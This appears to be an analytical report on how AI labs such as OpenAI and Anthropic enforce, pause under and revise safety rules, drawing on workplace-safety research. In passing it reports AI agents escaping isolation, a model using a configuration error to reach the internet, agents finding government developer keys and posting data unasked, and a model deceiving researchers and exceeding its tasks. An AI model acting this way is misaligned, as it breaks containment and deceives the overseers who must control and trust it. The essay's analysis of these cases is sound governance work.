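Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

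Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her that access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox and looked no different from hers. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour. The letter says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

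All three deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns that Astra was harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

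Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. The researchers have reputations to defend, and they can only report the reasons they were given. The main disagreement is over the word "clear". A general ban on sharing confidential material can be clear even if nobody has written down what an employee may tell an investigator the company has invited in. If so, OpenAI and Korbak could both be describing the same conduct accurately.

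Wang's case doesn't fit that explanation. She says she read an executive's email by accident and reported it herself, not that reading it was normal. Colleagues who believe her may conclude that admitting a mistake is dangerous, even if OpenAI dismissed her for something else.

### When the written rule and the working norm differ

Suppose a lab's written policy forbids staff to share internal documents with outsiders without approval, but everyone on a project breaks this rule by sending drafts to outside investigators, and managers know about it. If a manager then dismisses one of them, he can cite a genuine rule, but the others will know that they did the same thing and kept their jobs. They will naturally look for another reason their colleague was singled out.

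Enforcement can look selective even when the company has a good reason for it. The dismissed employee may have shared something far more sensitive than anyone else did, but if the company can't say so without describing it, colleagues see only that one person lost her job for a common practice. Or managers may have decided that the practice was too risky and that the written policy should apply from now on. The first person punished under a revived rule will have colleagues who did the same thing a month earlier. Korbak and colleagues make this complaint when they write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Staff who thought the conduct was normal would have seen any enforcement as selective, whether or not OpenAI chose its targets fairly.

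Colleagues can also read too much into who was punished. Suppose 40 people broke the policy, 10 of them are outspoken about safety, and the company dismisses three people, all outspoken. If it had picked the three at random, the chance of this would be about 1%, which looks very suspicious. But if only 12 people had any occasion to break the policy, because only they dealt with outside investigators, and 10 of them are outspoken, the chance rises to about 55%. Safety researchers are the people who talk to safety organisations, so they will mostly be the ones who break a rule about such conversations. The fact that all three people OpenAI punished worked on safety is therefore weak evidence that it punished them for their views.

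A comparison with other rules may trouble staff more. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework in February 2026, and nobody at the company was visibly punished. Three people accused of mishandling information lost their jobs. An employee could reasonably infer that OpenAI enforces secrecy more strictly than its safety framework. But the difference may instead reflect how hard it is to assign blame. Investigators can usually trace a shared document to one person, whereas several senior people typically approve a disputed release after a formal review, so there is no obvious individual to dismiss. Someone who sees only the outcomes can't tell which explanation is right.

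It is also uncertain whether the dismissals frightened people. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and to work in ways that used to be routine. Wang went further, warning that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". They presumably still know many people at OpenAI, but they are a party to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the staff. Forlini reports that employees were debating the dismissals inside the company, so at least some still felt able to discuss them.

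If the fear is real, it could weaken safety rules even if nobody's beliefs about them change. Outside investigators depend partly on employees to explain where the gaps are. An engineer who worries that she could be fired for a frank answer to METR may leave out a gap, which would then go unfixed. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would help staff whichever account of the dismissals is true, since even a company that had fairly enforced a clear policy would gain from showing people where it applies.

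### Who has been disciplined over a safety rule?

An engineer can learn little from these dismissals about whether she would be punished for skipping an access review. They show that OpenAI is willing to remove well-regarded researchers abruptly, which might make her more careful in general. But she already had reason to expect any company to guard its secrets, since doing so serves its commercial interests. Safety rules often work against those interests, so a company's willingness to enforce secrecy is a poor guide to whether it will enforce safety rules.

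A better signal would be a case of a lab disciplining someone for switching off a monitor or running a test outside its sandbox. The companies' public accounts of the summer's incidents don't include one. In August, OpenAI described new monitoring, isolation and security testing but didn't mention disciplining any employee. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) likewise describes technical changes but none involving individual responsibility. If nobody was disciplined, that may be appropriate, because gaps in the rules seem to explain much of what went wrong at OpenAI, and it would be unfair to punish people for breaking rules that didn't exist.

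The lack of a public case also doesn't mean that labs never discipline anyone over safety. A manager who moves an engineer off a project for ignoring a security procedure has no reason to announce it, and the engineer has even less reason to. Even the October dismissals might have stayed private, since the three researchers say they didn't give the story to the press.

### Safeguards before an incident

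Staff can learn more about how seriously a lab takes a safety rule when it stops work than when it dismisses someone, because stopping work means the lab itself gives up time or revenue. They learn less if something other than the rule, such as embarrassment after a public disaster, could explain the decision.

A lab's decision to stop work can tell employees more about whether it takes its stop rules seriously when no public incident came before it, because a careless lab is then less likely to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee thinks her lab is equally likely to be serious or careless about these rules. After a public incident, she expects a serious lab to stop 90% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time, so a stop should raise her confidence that her lab is serious only from 50% to 60%. Without an incident, she might expect a serious lab to stop 70% of the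 time and a careless one 10% of the time, so a stop should raise her confidence from 50% to about 88%.

Anthropic made such a decision in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for such decisions. Anthropic explained its reasoning publicly, so any employee could compare the decision with the rule.

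The burden on Anthropic was fairly modest, however. The company added filters aimed at a narrow range of questions about weapons and tightened the protection of its model weights, but it still launched the model. Staff could conclude that the company would accept extra work and some inconvenience to follow its policy, but not that it would give up a release.

### Pauses after an incident

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 disrupted more work and were backed by a written rule in the Preparedness Framework. Employees could see the effects in their own work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had stopped its models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed each workload individually. When it later began moving Astra work to more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment research first, and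 a researcher whose product experiment was still waiting would have noticed that priority.

Chief executive Sam Altman gave a less precise explanation. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That principle is broader than the framework's threshold for cyberattacks. An employee who heard both explanations could have been unsure whether the written rule or Altman's judgement had stopped the work. The difference matters for future decisions because a rule is more likely than a judgement to survive a change of mood or of chief executive.

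Anthropic also paused some training after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan reports that the company halted training of unreleased models for several weeks and disclosed this around the start of September. In mid-August, according to Axios, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. These positions are compatible, since a company can choose a pause it doesn't consider necessary. But the dates suggest that training was already paused when Anthropic made that statement, in which case some employees knew of the pause while the company was publicly saying that one wasn't required.

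Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause six months earlier, so this pause looks voluntary. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were worried, but weaker evidence that they would feel bound by a rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses at both companies but told Nolan that the industry needed something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Ad hoc decisions give staff little idea of what would trigger the next pause.

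Another of Anthropic's measures may have been a stronger signal. The company says it began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the July incidents. Their colleagues on product teams would have noticed them leave. The move doesn't enforce any particular rule, but it makes it more believable that someone will have time to check whether people follow the security rules.

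### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in late September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company did so hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for the Department of Education's data, though they obtained only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

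Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) later gave a different cause for the pause. In September, one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had resumed training by 24 October, so it probably lost about four weeks of work on its most capable models.

Staff who knew only about the federal websites might have thought OpenAI was reacting to bad publicity, but those who knew about the configuration error would have seen the company stop its most valuable training because one model had got limited access to the internet. In June, by contrast, on-call staff had let a test continue after agents escaped their isolation. For an engineer who knew about both decisions, the decision to stop training was probably the best evidence of the year that OpenAI had become stricter about containment.

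It is much less clear whether OpenAI was applying a rule. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left it to judge whether it was confident enough. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. That could reassure staff that stopping is now a normal part of the work, but they can't tell from it how serious a problem has to be before work stops.

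### The launch that didn't happen

Days after that pause began, news broke that OpenAI would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was due in October and was supposed to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relied on a Wall Street Journal report, says that in internal testing the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

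Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay instead of a cancellation, which would have been a considerably larger sacrifice. OpenAI also had other new models to offer its customers, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. Withholding its only new model while a competitor's was on sale would have cost the company more.

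It is unclear who made the decision or what rule they applied. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cover what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack, while the reported faults concern how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave. OpenAI may have applied an internal standard for alignment, or its leaders may simply have decided they didn't want to sell a model that lied to its developers.

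The decision could still matter a great deal to the people who test models, even without a rule. The rushed launch of GPT-4o in 2024 had given testers reason to suspect that nothing they found would change a launch date. In September 2026, they found serious faults and the launch didn't go ahead. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time, so testers might wonder what would have happened without it. But they now had at least one recent case in which their results had apparently mattered more than the release schedule.

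## When is it better to change or drop a rule than to enforce it?

It is better to change or drop a rule when following it doesn't make the work safer, or when people can't follow it and still do their jobs. A rule that is only burdensome is a harder case, because most useful safety rules are burdensome to some degree. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause is one of these harder cases, and the company's reasons support only part of what it did.

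### Limits or aids?

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) describes two views of rules in research on workplace safety. In the first, experts work out the safest way to do a job in advance, and rules limit the choices of fallible workers who might take short cuts, so managers should treat a violation as bad behaviour and stop it. In the second, no rulebook can cover everything that happens on a real job. Rules are aids that skilled workers know how to adapt, so a violation may reveal a fault in the rule. Hale and Borys wanted managers to combine the two views by monitoring how rules work in practice and adapting them.

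Skilled people can adapt rules well only if they find out when they have made a mistake. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) studied British road crews, who risked vibration white finger, a painful condition caused by years of using vibrating tools. Workers often told her they had done the job for 20 years without problems, and she saw some drilling without the anti-vibration gloves their employer supplied. The rule was sound, but their experience misled them because the harm came late and only to some.

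Rules against catastrophic risks from AI are like the gloves in this respect. An engineer could ignore such a rule for years without seeing any harm, so her experience is poor evidence that the rule is useless. She is a much better judge of whether a form asks for information that nobody reads.

### Safety clutter

Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities done in the name of safety that don't make the work safer. They attributed it to duplication, applying rules too generally, and specifying too much detail. A lab would create clutter if it made engineers describe the same risk to two committees, or applied the controls for its most capable model to a toy model that could run on a phone. Clutter tends to build up because adding a rule is easier than removing one. Nobody is blamed for requiring an unnecessary form, but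 a manager who removes a check may be blamed for the next accident.

If employees judge one rule by how managers treat others, useless procedures can weaken compliance with useful ones as well as waste time. Busy people will skip the useless procedures first, and managers who know they are useless will be reluctant to punish anyone, so staff will see many breaches go unpunished. Strict enforcement would avoid that, but it could make staff respect managers less, and in Tyler's view most compliance depends on that respect.

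Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' finding that trivial rules can help a group doesn't apply to a form that everyone skips. The trivial rules in their simulation helped only when they took little effort to follow and members were unsure whether others would enforce rules. The form takes six hours, and people already know that nobody enforces it.

### When the rule forces the violation

*The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* (Mascini, 2005) studies a Dutch coke factory whose accident rate had stayed above average despite heavy spending on safety. Mascini spent a month with its work shifts in 1995, and three years later he collected 104 questionnaires and interviewed 69 people. Staff rated the importance of safe and healthy production at 4.6 out of 5 and followed most of the rules without hesitation, but they also broke rules regularly.

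Mascini blamed a worker only if he had knowingly taken a risk and nothing had hindered him from complying. Some violations met that test. One repairman had moved his fire hoses and extinguishers to another oven, then remembered two bolts he still had to grind at the first, and decided not to drag the equipment back. But the reasons people gave for other violations made Mascini doubt that the rules are always good and rule-breakers always wrong. If he is right, tightening enforcement after an accident won't always help.

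Iszatt-White's study of road crews shows how a rule can go wrong. It cites earlier research by Hale and colleagues, who found that workers sometimes have to break general rules imposed by their organisation to get the job done. A crew without the right equipment, for example, may have to choose between improvising and stopping. The company also required electricians to work in pairs. A manager asked whether one of them had to stop whenever the other went to the toilet, and a safety adviser suspected that one usually sat in the vehicle with a newspaper while the other worked in the basket. Punishing crews that sent only one electrician would have ensured that two turned up, but not that the second watched the first.

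These examples need different remedies. Enforcement might have worked on the repairman, but the crew needed equipment and the rule on pairs needed rewriting. The evidence comes largely from what people chose to tell a researcher, and Iszatt-White warns that workers may have behaved differently around her. It still gives managers a good reason to ask why someone broke a rule before punishing them. Suppose an AI lab requires two people to approve access to model weights, but has only one authorised person on duty at night. If a training run fails then, somebody will probably find a way round the rule. Putting a second approver on call would do more good than a reprimand.

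### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". This promise to pause served a purpose. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against questions about weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include most of the demanding safeguards, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

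The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a company would be most tempted to cut corners.

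### The case for dropping it

Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the change by telling TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy likewise argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

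Holden Karnofsky argues that removing the automatic pause makes it easier for Anthropic's experts to report what they believe. Under the old rule, crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, which put pressure on the company to find that its models were below the thresholds.

That is a real problem, but the argument applies to any rule with an expensive consequence. If a gas alarm shuts down a factory, the managers have a reason to doubt the alarm. They could remove that reason by no longer shutting down when it sounds, or by having someone who isn't responsible for production read it. Version 3.0 partly adopts the second remedy by requiring outside review of some Risk Reports, though the reviewers can only publish their disagreements and can't stop anything.

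Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case when it asked governments and competitors to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the strictest of RAND's security standards was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It was surely right, because a rule written so that nobody can break it would have been symbolic.

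### "That's not how commitments work"

Critics answered that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can remove a rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. One of them wrote this in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post explaining the change. He also said that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. After the change, a board member used the same image to describe what Anthropic no longer wanted to do, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Another critic said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions.

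Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He was surprised that the critics gave so few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His earlier writing had recommended escape clauses, which would let a company stop following its commitments if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. In his own post, he says his hopes for such policies, which included giving governments a starting point for regulation, didn't depend on "commitments being ironclad".

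This is a good defence of Karnofsky's consistency but a weaker defence of Anthropic's. Version 3.0 says the previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If competition was always going to be a reason to drop the commitment, Anthropic could have included an escape clause for it and let employees decide how much the commitment was worth.

Employees may have relied on the promise to pause more than anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say how many had that promise in mind. Those who did would have the most reason to feel cheated, and they probably include some of the people who care most about following safety rules.

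### A thinner framework for the law

Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53 before it dropped the promise. Gallagher reports that this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic could rewrite without changing what it had promised under the law.

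By Gallagher's account, when Anthropic decided which of its promises a court could hold it to, it chose the vaguer ones. Gallagher sees this as minimising commitments. A more charitable reading is that a company will promise less if every promise could lead to a lawsuit, so a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher. Both readings could be true, but to an employee, the document a promise appears in signals how firmly the company will be held to it.

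### What happened next

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still cited the July version in mid-November. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. Version 3.0 had promised unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) reduced this to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was extremely sensitive, but fewer employees can now check for themselves whether the company follows its policy.

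As Anthropic's models approached its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, the company also rewrote that threshold twice. In February, meeting it meant compressing two years of progress into one. In April the company specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. An employee could reasonably have suspected that Anthropic was changing the threshold to avoid reaching it.

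But Zinner reports that Anthropic then told American regulators in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as its current models hadn't met the threshold on their own. METR, which had seen the unredacted evidence up to July, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's figures, just short of double.

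This is what Karnofsky's argument predicts. In February, under the old policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a related threshold, though it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder. Nine months later, when meeting a threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause, it declared one met based on a forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the thresholds differ and the later models were more capable. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that hides a known risk. The declaration is less impressive because it requires little of Anthropic. It commits the company to better logging, security research and outside review, but requires a delay only if Anthropic's safeguards fall short and the company either has a clear lead or has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level have contained the risk.

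Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also adopted a small new rule that it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

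Fourteen days may well be too short to protect against runaway progress. But employees can check this rule more easily than the old promise, because any researcher with access to the new model can count the days. If Anthropic keeps to the rule when a competitor is ahead, staff will have evidence that the company keeps its word under pressure, which they never got from the old promise because it was never tested.

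### Two lessons for staff

Openly revising a rule can strengthen employees' belief in written rules. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, published its reasons and accepted a good deal of criticism. A company that didn't care about the promise could have left it in place and ignored it, as people at Gouldner's gypsum plant did with the smoking ban. An employee could infer that Anthropic's leaders feel bound by the text, since they changed it rather than break it.

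An engineer could also infer that leaders will change a rule whenever it becomes too burdensome, and so feel bound only by rules they are happy to follow. She can't rewrite the access rules when they delay her work, so a revision by leaders may look to her like a privilege of rank. That resembles selective enforcement, even though nobody has broken a rule.

No study found so far has measured which lesson Anthropic's staff drew. The first lesson seems more likely to apply to rules that the same leaders have little reason to change, such as the controls on model weights, since a theft would hurt the company. The second should worry employees most about rules that could stop a launch. A lab could make the second less likely by giving engineers the same right as leaders to propose changes to a bad rule and get an answer. In early 2026 Anthropic gave staff a way to ask informally whether something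 might violate the policy, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). That is useful for interpreting a rule but doesn't help staff improve it.

### Telling revision from retreat

Employees and outsiders can compare revisions on four points. The table shows three of them for changes that made Anthropic's policy less demanding.

| Change | Had the rule begun to bind? | Stated reason | Replacement |
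|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests every six months instead of three, October 2024 | Yes; staff had recently finished three days late | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | More thorough testing |
| Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders, May 2025 | Almost; the standard first applied about a week later | Theft by a few employees would add little to the risk in question | None mentioned in the log |
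| General promise to pause dropped, February 2026 | Not yet, but one threshold was getting hard to rule out | Competition, ambiguous tests, politics, safeguards that one company can't achieve | Delay in two situations, public goals, Risk Reports |
| Unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, July 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information in a growing company | Lightly redacted reports for the others |

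A revision is more credible before anyone knows which launch it will help. But people often discover that a rule is bad only by trying to follow it, so a late change doesn't always mean the lab is backing down. Anthropic's October 2024 change came right after a missed deadline, yet it looks honest because the company disclosed the lapse itself and rushed tests are a plausible problem. The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse because Anthropic lowered the standard days before it had to meet it, though the company called the change minor and its reasoning may be sound.

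Two questions help in judging a company's reasons for changing a rule: did it learn something new, and does what it learned justify this particular change? Anthropic learned from experience that its tests were ambiguous, but that is a reason to improve the tests or to take precautions when in doubt, as the company did in May 2025, not to drop the pause. Competition is a reason to drop the pause, but it was hardly new. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Governments' failure to act was newer and is probably Anthropic's best reason.

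A revision deserves more trust if someone who gains nothing from the launch could have blocked it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is better than letting one official waive a rule alone, as happened before the Challenger disaster, but the Trust can't veto changes. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that Karnofsky and Amodei both stood to become very rich when Anthropic sold shares, Karnofsky through his wife.

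A company that revises a safety rule honestly should leave something in place that can still delay its work or cost it money. Version 3.0 has one such provision besides the two conditions for delay. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trust can therefore veto the argument that the company is most likely to use. The public goals are weaker because Anthropic can change them, although it says it will try not to lower them just because it can't reach them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways round its weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule.

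By these tests, the February 2026 rewrite was partly an honest revision and partly a retreat. Anthropic acted openly, before the rule had forced a pause, and replaced the rule with some real checks. But it gave up the one promise that would have bound it in a close race against a careless competitor, mainly for a reason it could have foreseen when it made the promise.

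## Which kinds of enforcement keep people following rules?

The strongest evidence is for inspections that can end in a penalty, though they reduced injuries by less than 10% in the main estimates. Publicity about violations and feedback to supervisors had larger effects, but each finding rests mostly on one study. All this research took place outside AI labs, so a lab that copies these methods would be making an educated guess that they will work there.

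### Inspections and penalties

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar businesses that the agency hadn't picked. The inspected businesses afterwards had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The published confidence interval for the fall in injuries, converted from logarithms, is about 2% to 16%. There was no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

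In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) likened the study to a clinical trial and said the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The analogy is slightly generous because, although the agency chose whom to inspect at random, the researchers had to pick the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rated the study's causal evidence as only moderate.

A larger study used a true lottery, which the federal agency OSHA ran between 2001 and 2010 to choose inspection targets among 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that an inspection reduced injuries involving time off work by about 4% over four years, with a p-value of .07. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the reduction at 9% over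 five years. The lower figure comes from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance. It probably understates the effect, because it doesn't adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that were inspected within three years anyway.

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covers 43 studies. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*, the review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties don't.

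The second claim is less certain than the first, because inspectors penalise workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces have more room to improve than ones with clean reports. Some inspections also follow a bad accident, and Levine points out that injury rates usually fall after a spike whether or not an inspector comes. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, called for randomised trials of enforcement methods because better evidence was lacking.

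If an auditor at an AI lab finds skipped access reviews, sending a polite note probably won't achieve much. The scientists at the American university that Basbug and colleagues studied ignored two such letters and acted on the third, which threatened to close their laboratories. The penalty needn't be severe. If a system suspended an engineer's access until she did the overdue review, the penalty would be small but certain, and Nagin's review of deterrence suggests that certainty matters more than severity.

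### Telling everyone else

An inspection mostly affects the workplace inspected. If people also learn from penalties imposed on others, publicity should spread the effect, and Johnson (2020) found that it did in *Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009 OSHA adopted a common policy of sending local newspapers and the trade press a release about any inspection that led to a fine above a cutoff, usually $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so he compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each one.

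After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. An earlier draft conservatively put that number at 40 or more, so the figure depends a good deal on how it is calculated, but even 40 inspections would take far more work than a press release.

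Publicity seems to work by giving someone a reason to pressure the employer. Johnson found in a draft (2017) that compliance improved only where unions were strong, and later described the effect there as "much larger" (Johnson, 2022). AI researchers may have similar bargaining power because they are hard to replace, but they would have to hear about the breach and care about it. The draft also cites research which found that American environmental inspections reduced violations across the whole state when they ended in a fine, but had no detectable effect otherwise.

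*Salience of Law Enforcement* (Dur and Vollaard, 2018) reports an experiment with a cheaper kind of publicity in the Dutch city of Heerlen. Two officers there searched illegally dumped rubbish bags for names and addresses and fined the owners €90. About 5% of dumped bags led to a fine, so dumping a bag cost €4.50 on average and saved a €1 fee. People kept doing it, perhaps because the fine came by post and no neighbour saw it. In the experiment, the officers put bright orange labels announcing the fine on the bags they searched at a randomly chosen half of 56 sites for five weeks.

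Dumping fell by about 30%, although this was only marginally significant. It fell by 55% in weeks when the officers labelled about 40% of the bags, but didn't fall when they labelled only 10%.

The real reduction may have been much smaller, because some residents apparently took their rubbish to unlabelled sites nearby. Where there were labelled sites within walking distance, the estimated effect was 67%, but part of this came from extra rubbish at the unlabelled sites. Where there were none, the estimated effect was 5% and could easily have been zero. The reduction also seemed to fade after the officers stopped using the labels. Similarly, if a lab visibly enforced one rule, people in a hurry might switch to a short cut that nobody was checking.

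Dur and Vollaard also warn that if people think enforcement is stricter than it is, showing them the truth could make them less careful. A lab that acts on one breach in fifty should therefore enforce its rules more often before announcing its enforcement rate.

### What supervisors talk about

Employees hear from their own manager far more often than from an auditor. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) tested whether changing how supervisors talked with workers would change safety climate. They worked with 26 supervisors at a company that built large metal structures. Students phoned workers at random times and asked how much safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to matter to their supervisor in their last conversation.

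Thirteen supervisors, chosen almost entirely at random, then had two private sessions six weeks apart. Each saw a chart of his workers' answers and set himself a target for the next round. Graduate students with about an hour's training ran the sessions, which lasted up to 45 minutes. The other thirteen supervisors got no feedback until the study ended.

| Measure | Teams whose supervisor had feedback | Other teams |
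|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, out of 5 | 3.32, then 3.93 | 3.19, then 3.29 |
| Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour, out of 5 | 2.81, then 3.20 | 2.75, then 2.93 |
| Workload, out of 5 | 2.75, then 2.37 | 2.73, then 2.64 |
| Outside safety audit, out of 10 | 6.01, then 7.79 | 6.23, then 6.09 |

The audit scores are the most persuasive result because the two outside consultants who gave them didn't know which supervisors had received feedback. The lower workload suggests that supervisors achieved the change partly by pushing less hard for speed, which a company would have to accept.

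The trial was small and took place in one company, and Zohar and Polachek took their last measurements six to eight weeks after the feedback ended. They had planned a follow-up a year later but cancelled it when the company changed hands. There also seems to be a mistake in how they reported the phone interviews, because the average teamwork scores in three of the four sets of interviews are below the lowest score the scale allowed. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) offers some support from a setting closer to an AI lab. Among 520 health care employees in five organisations, those who took part in a broader programme had better scores for safety climate and behaviour afterwards than a control group.

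The supervisors learned to discuss safety and production together, instead of talking about the schedule and adding a general reminder to be careful. In a lab, a team leader might say that the model will launch on Thursday if the cyber tests are finished by Tuesday. An engineer who hears this learns that the launch would be delayed if the tests ran late.

### Watching someone put it right

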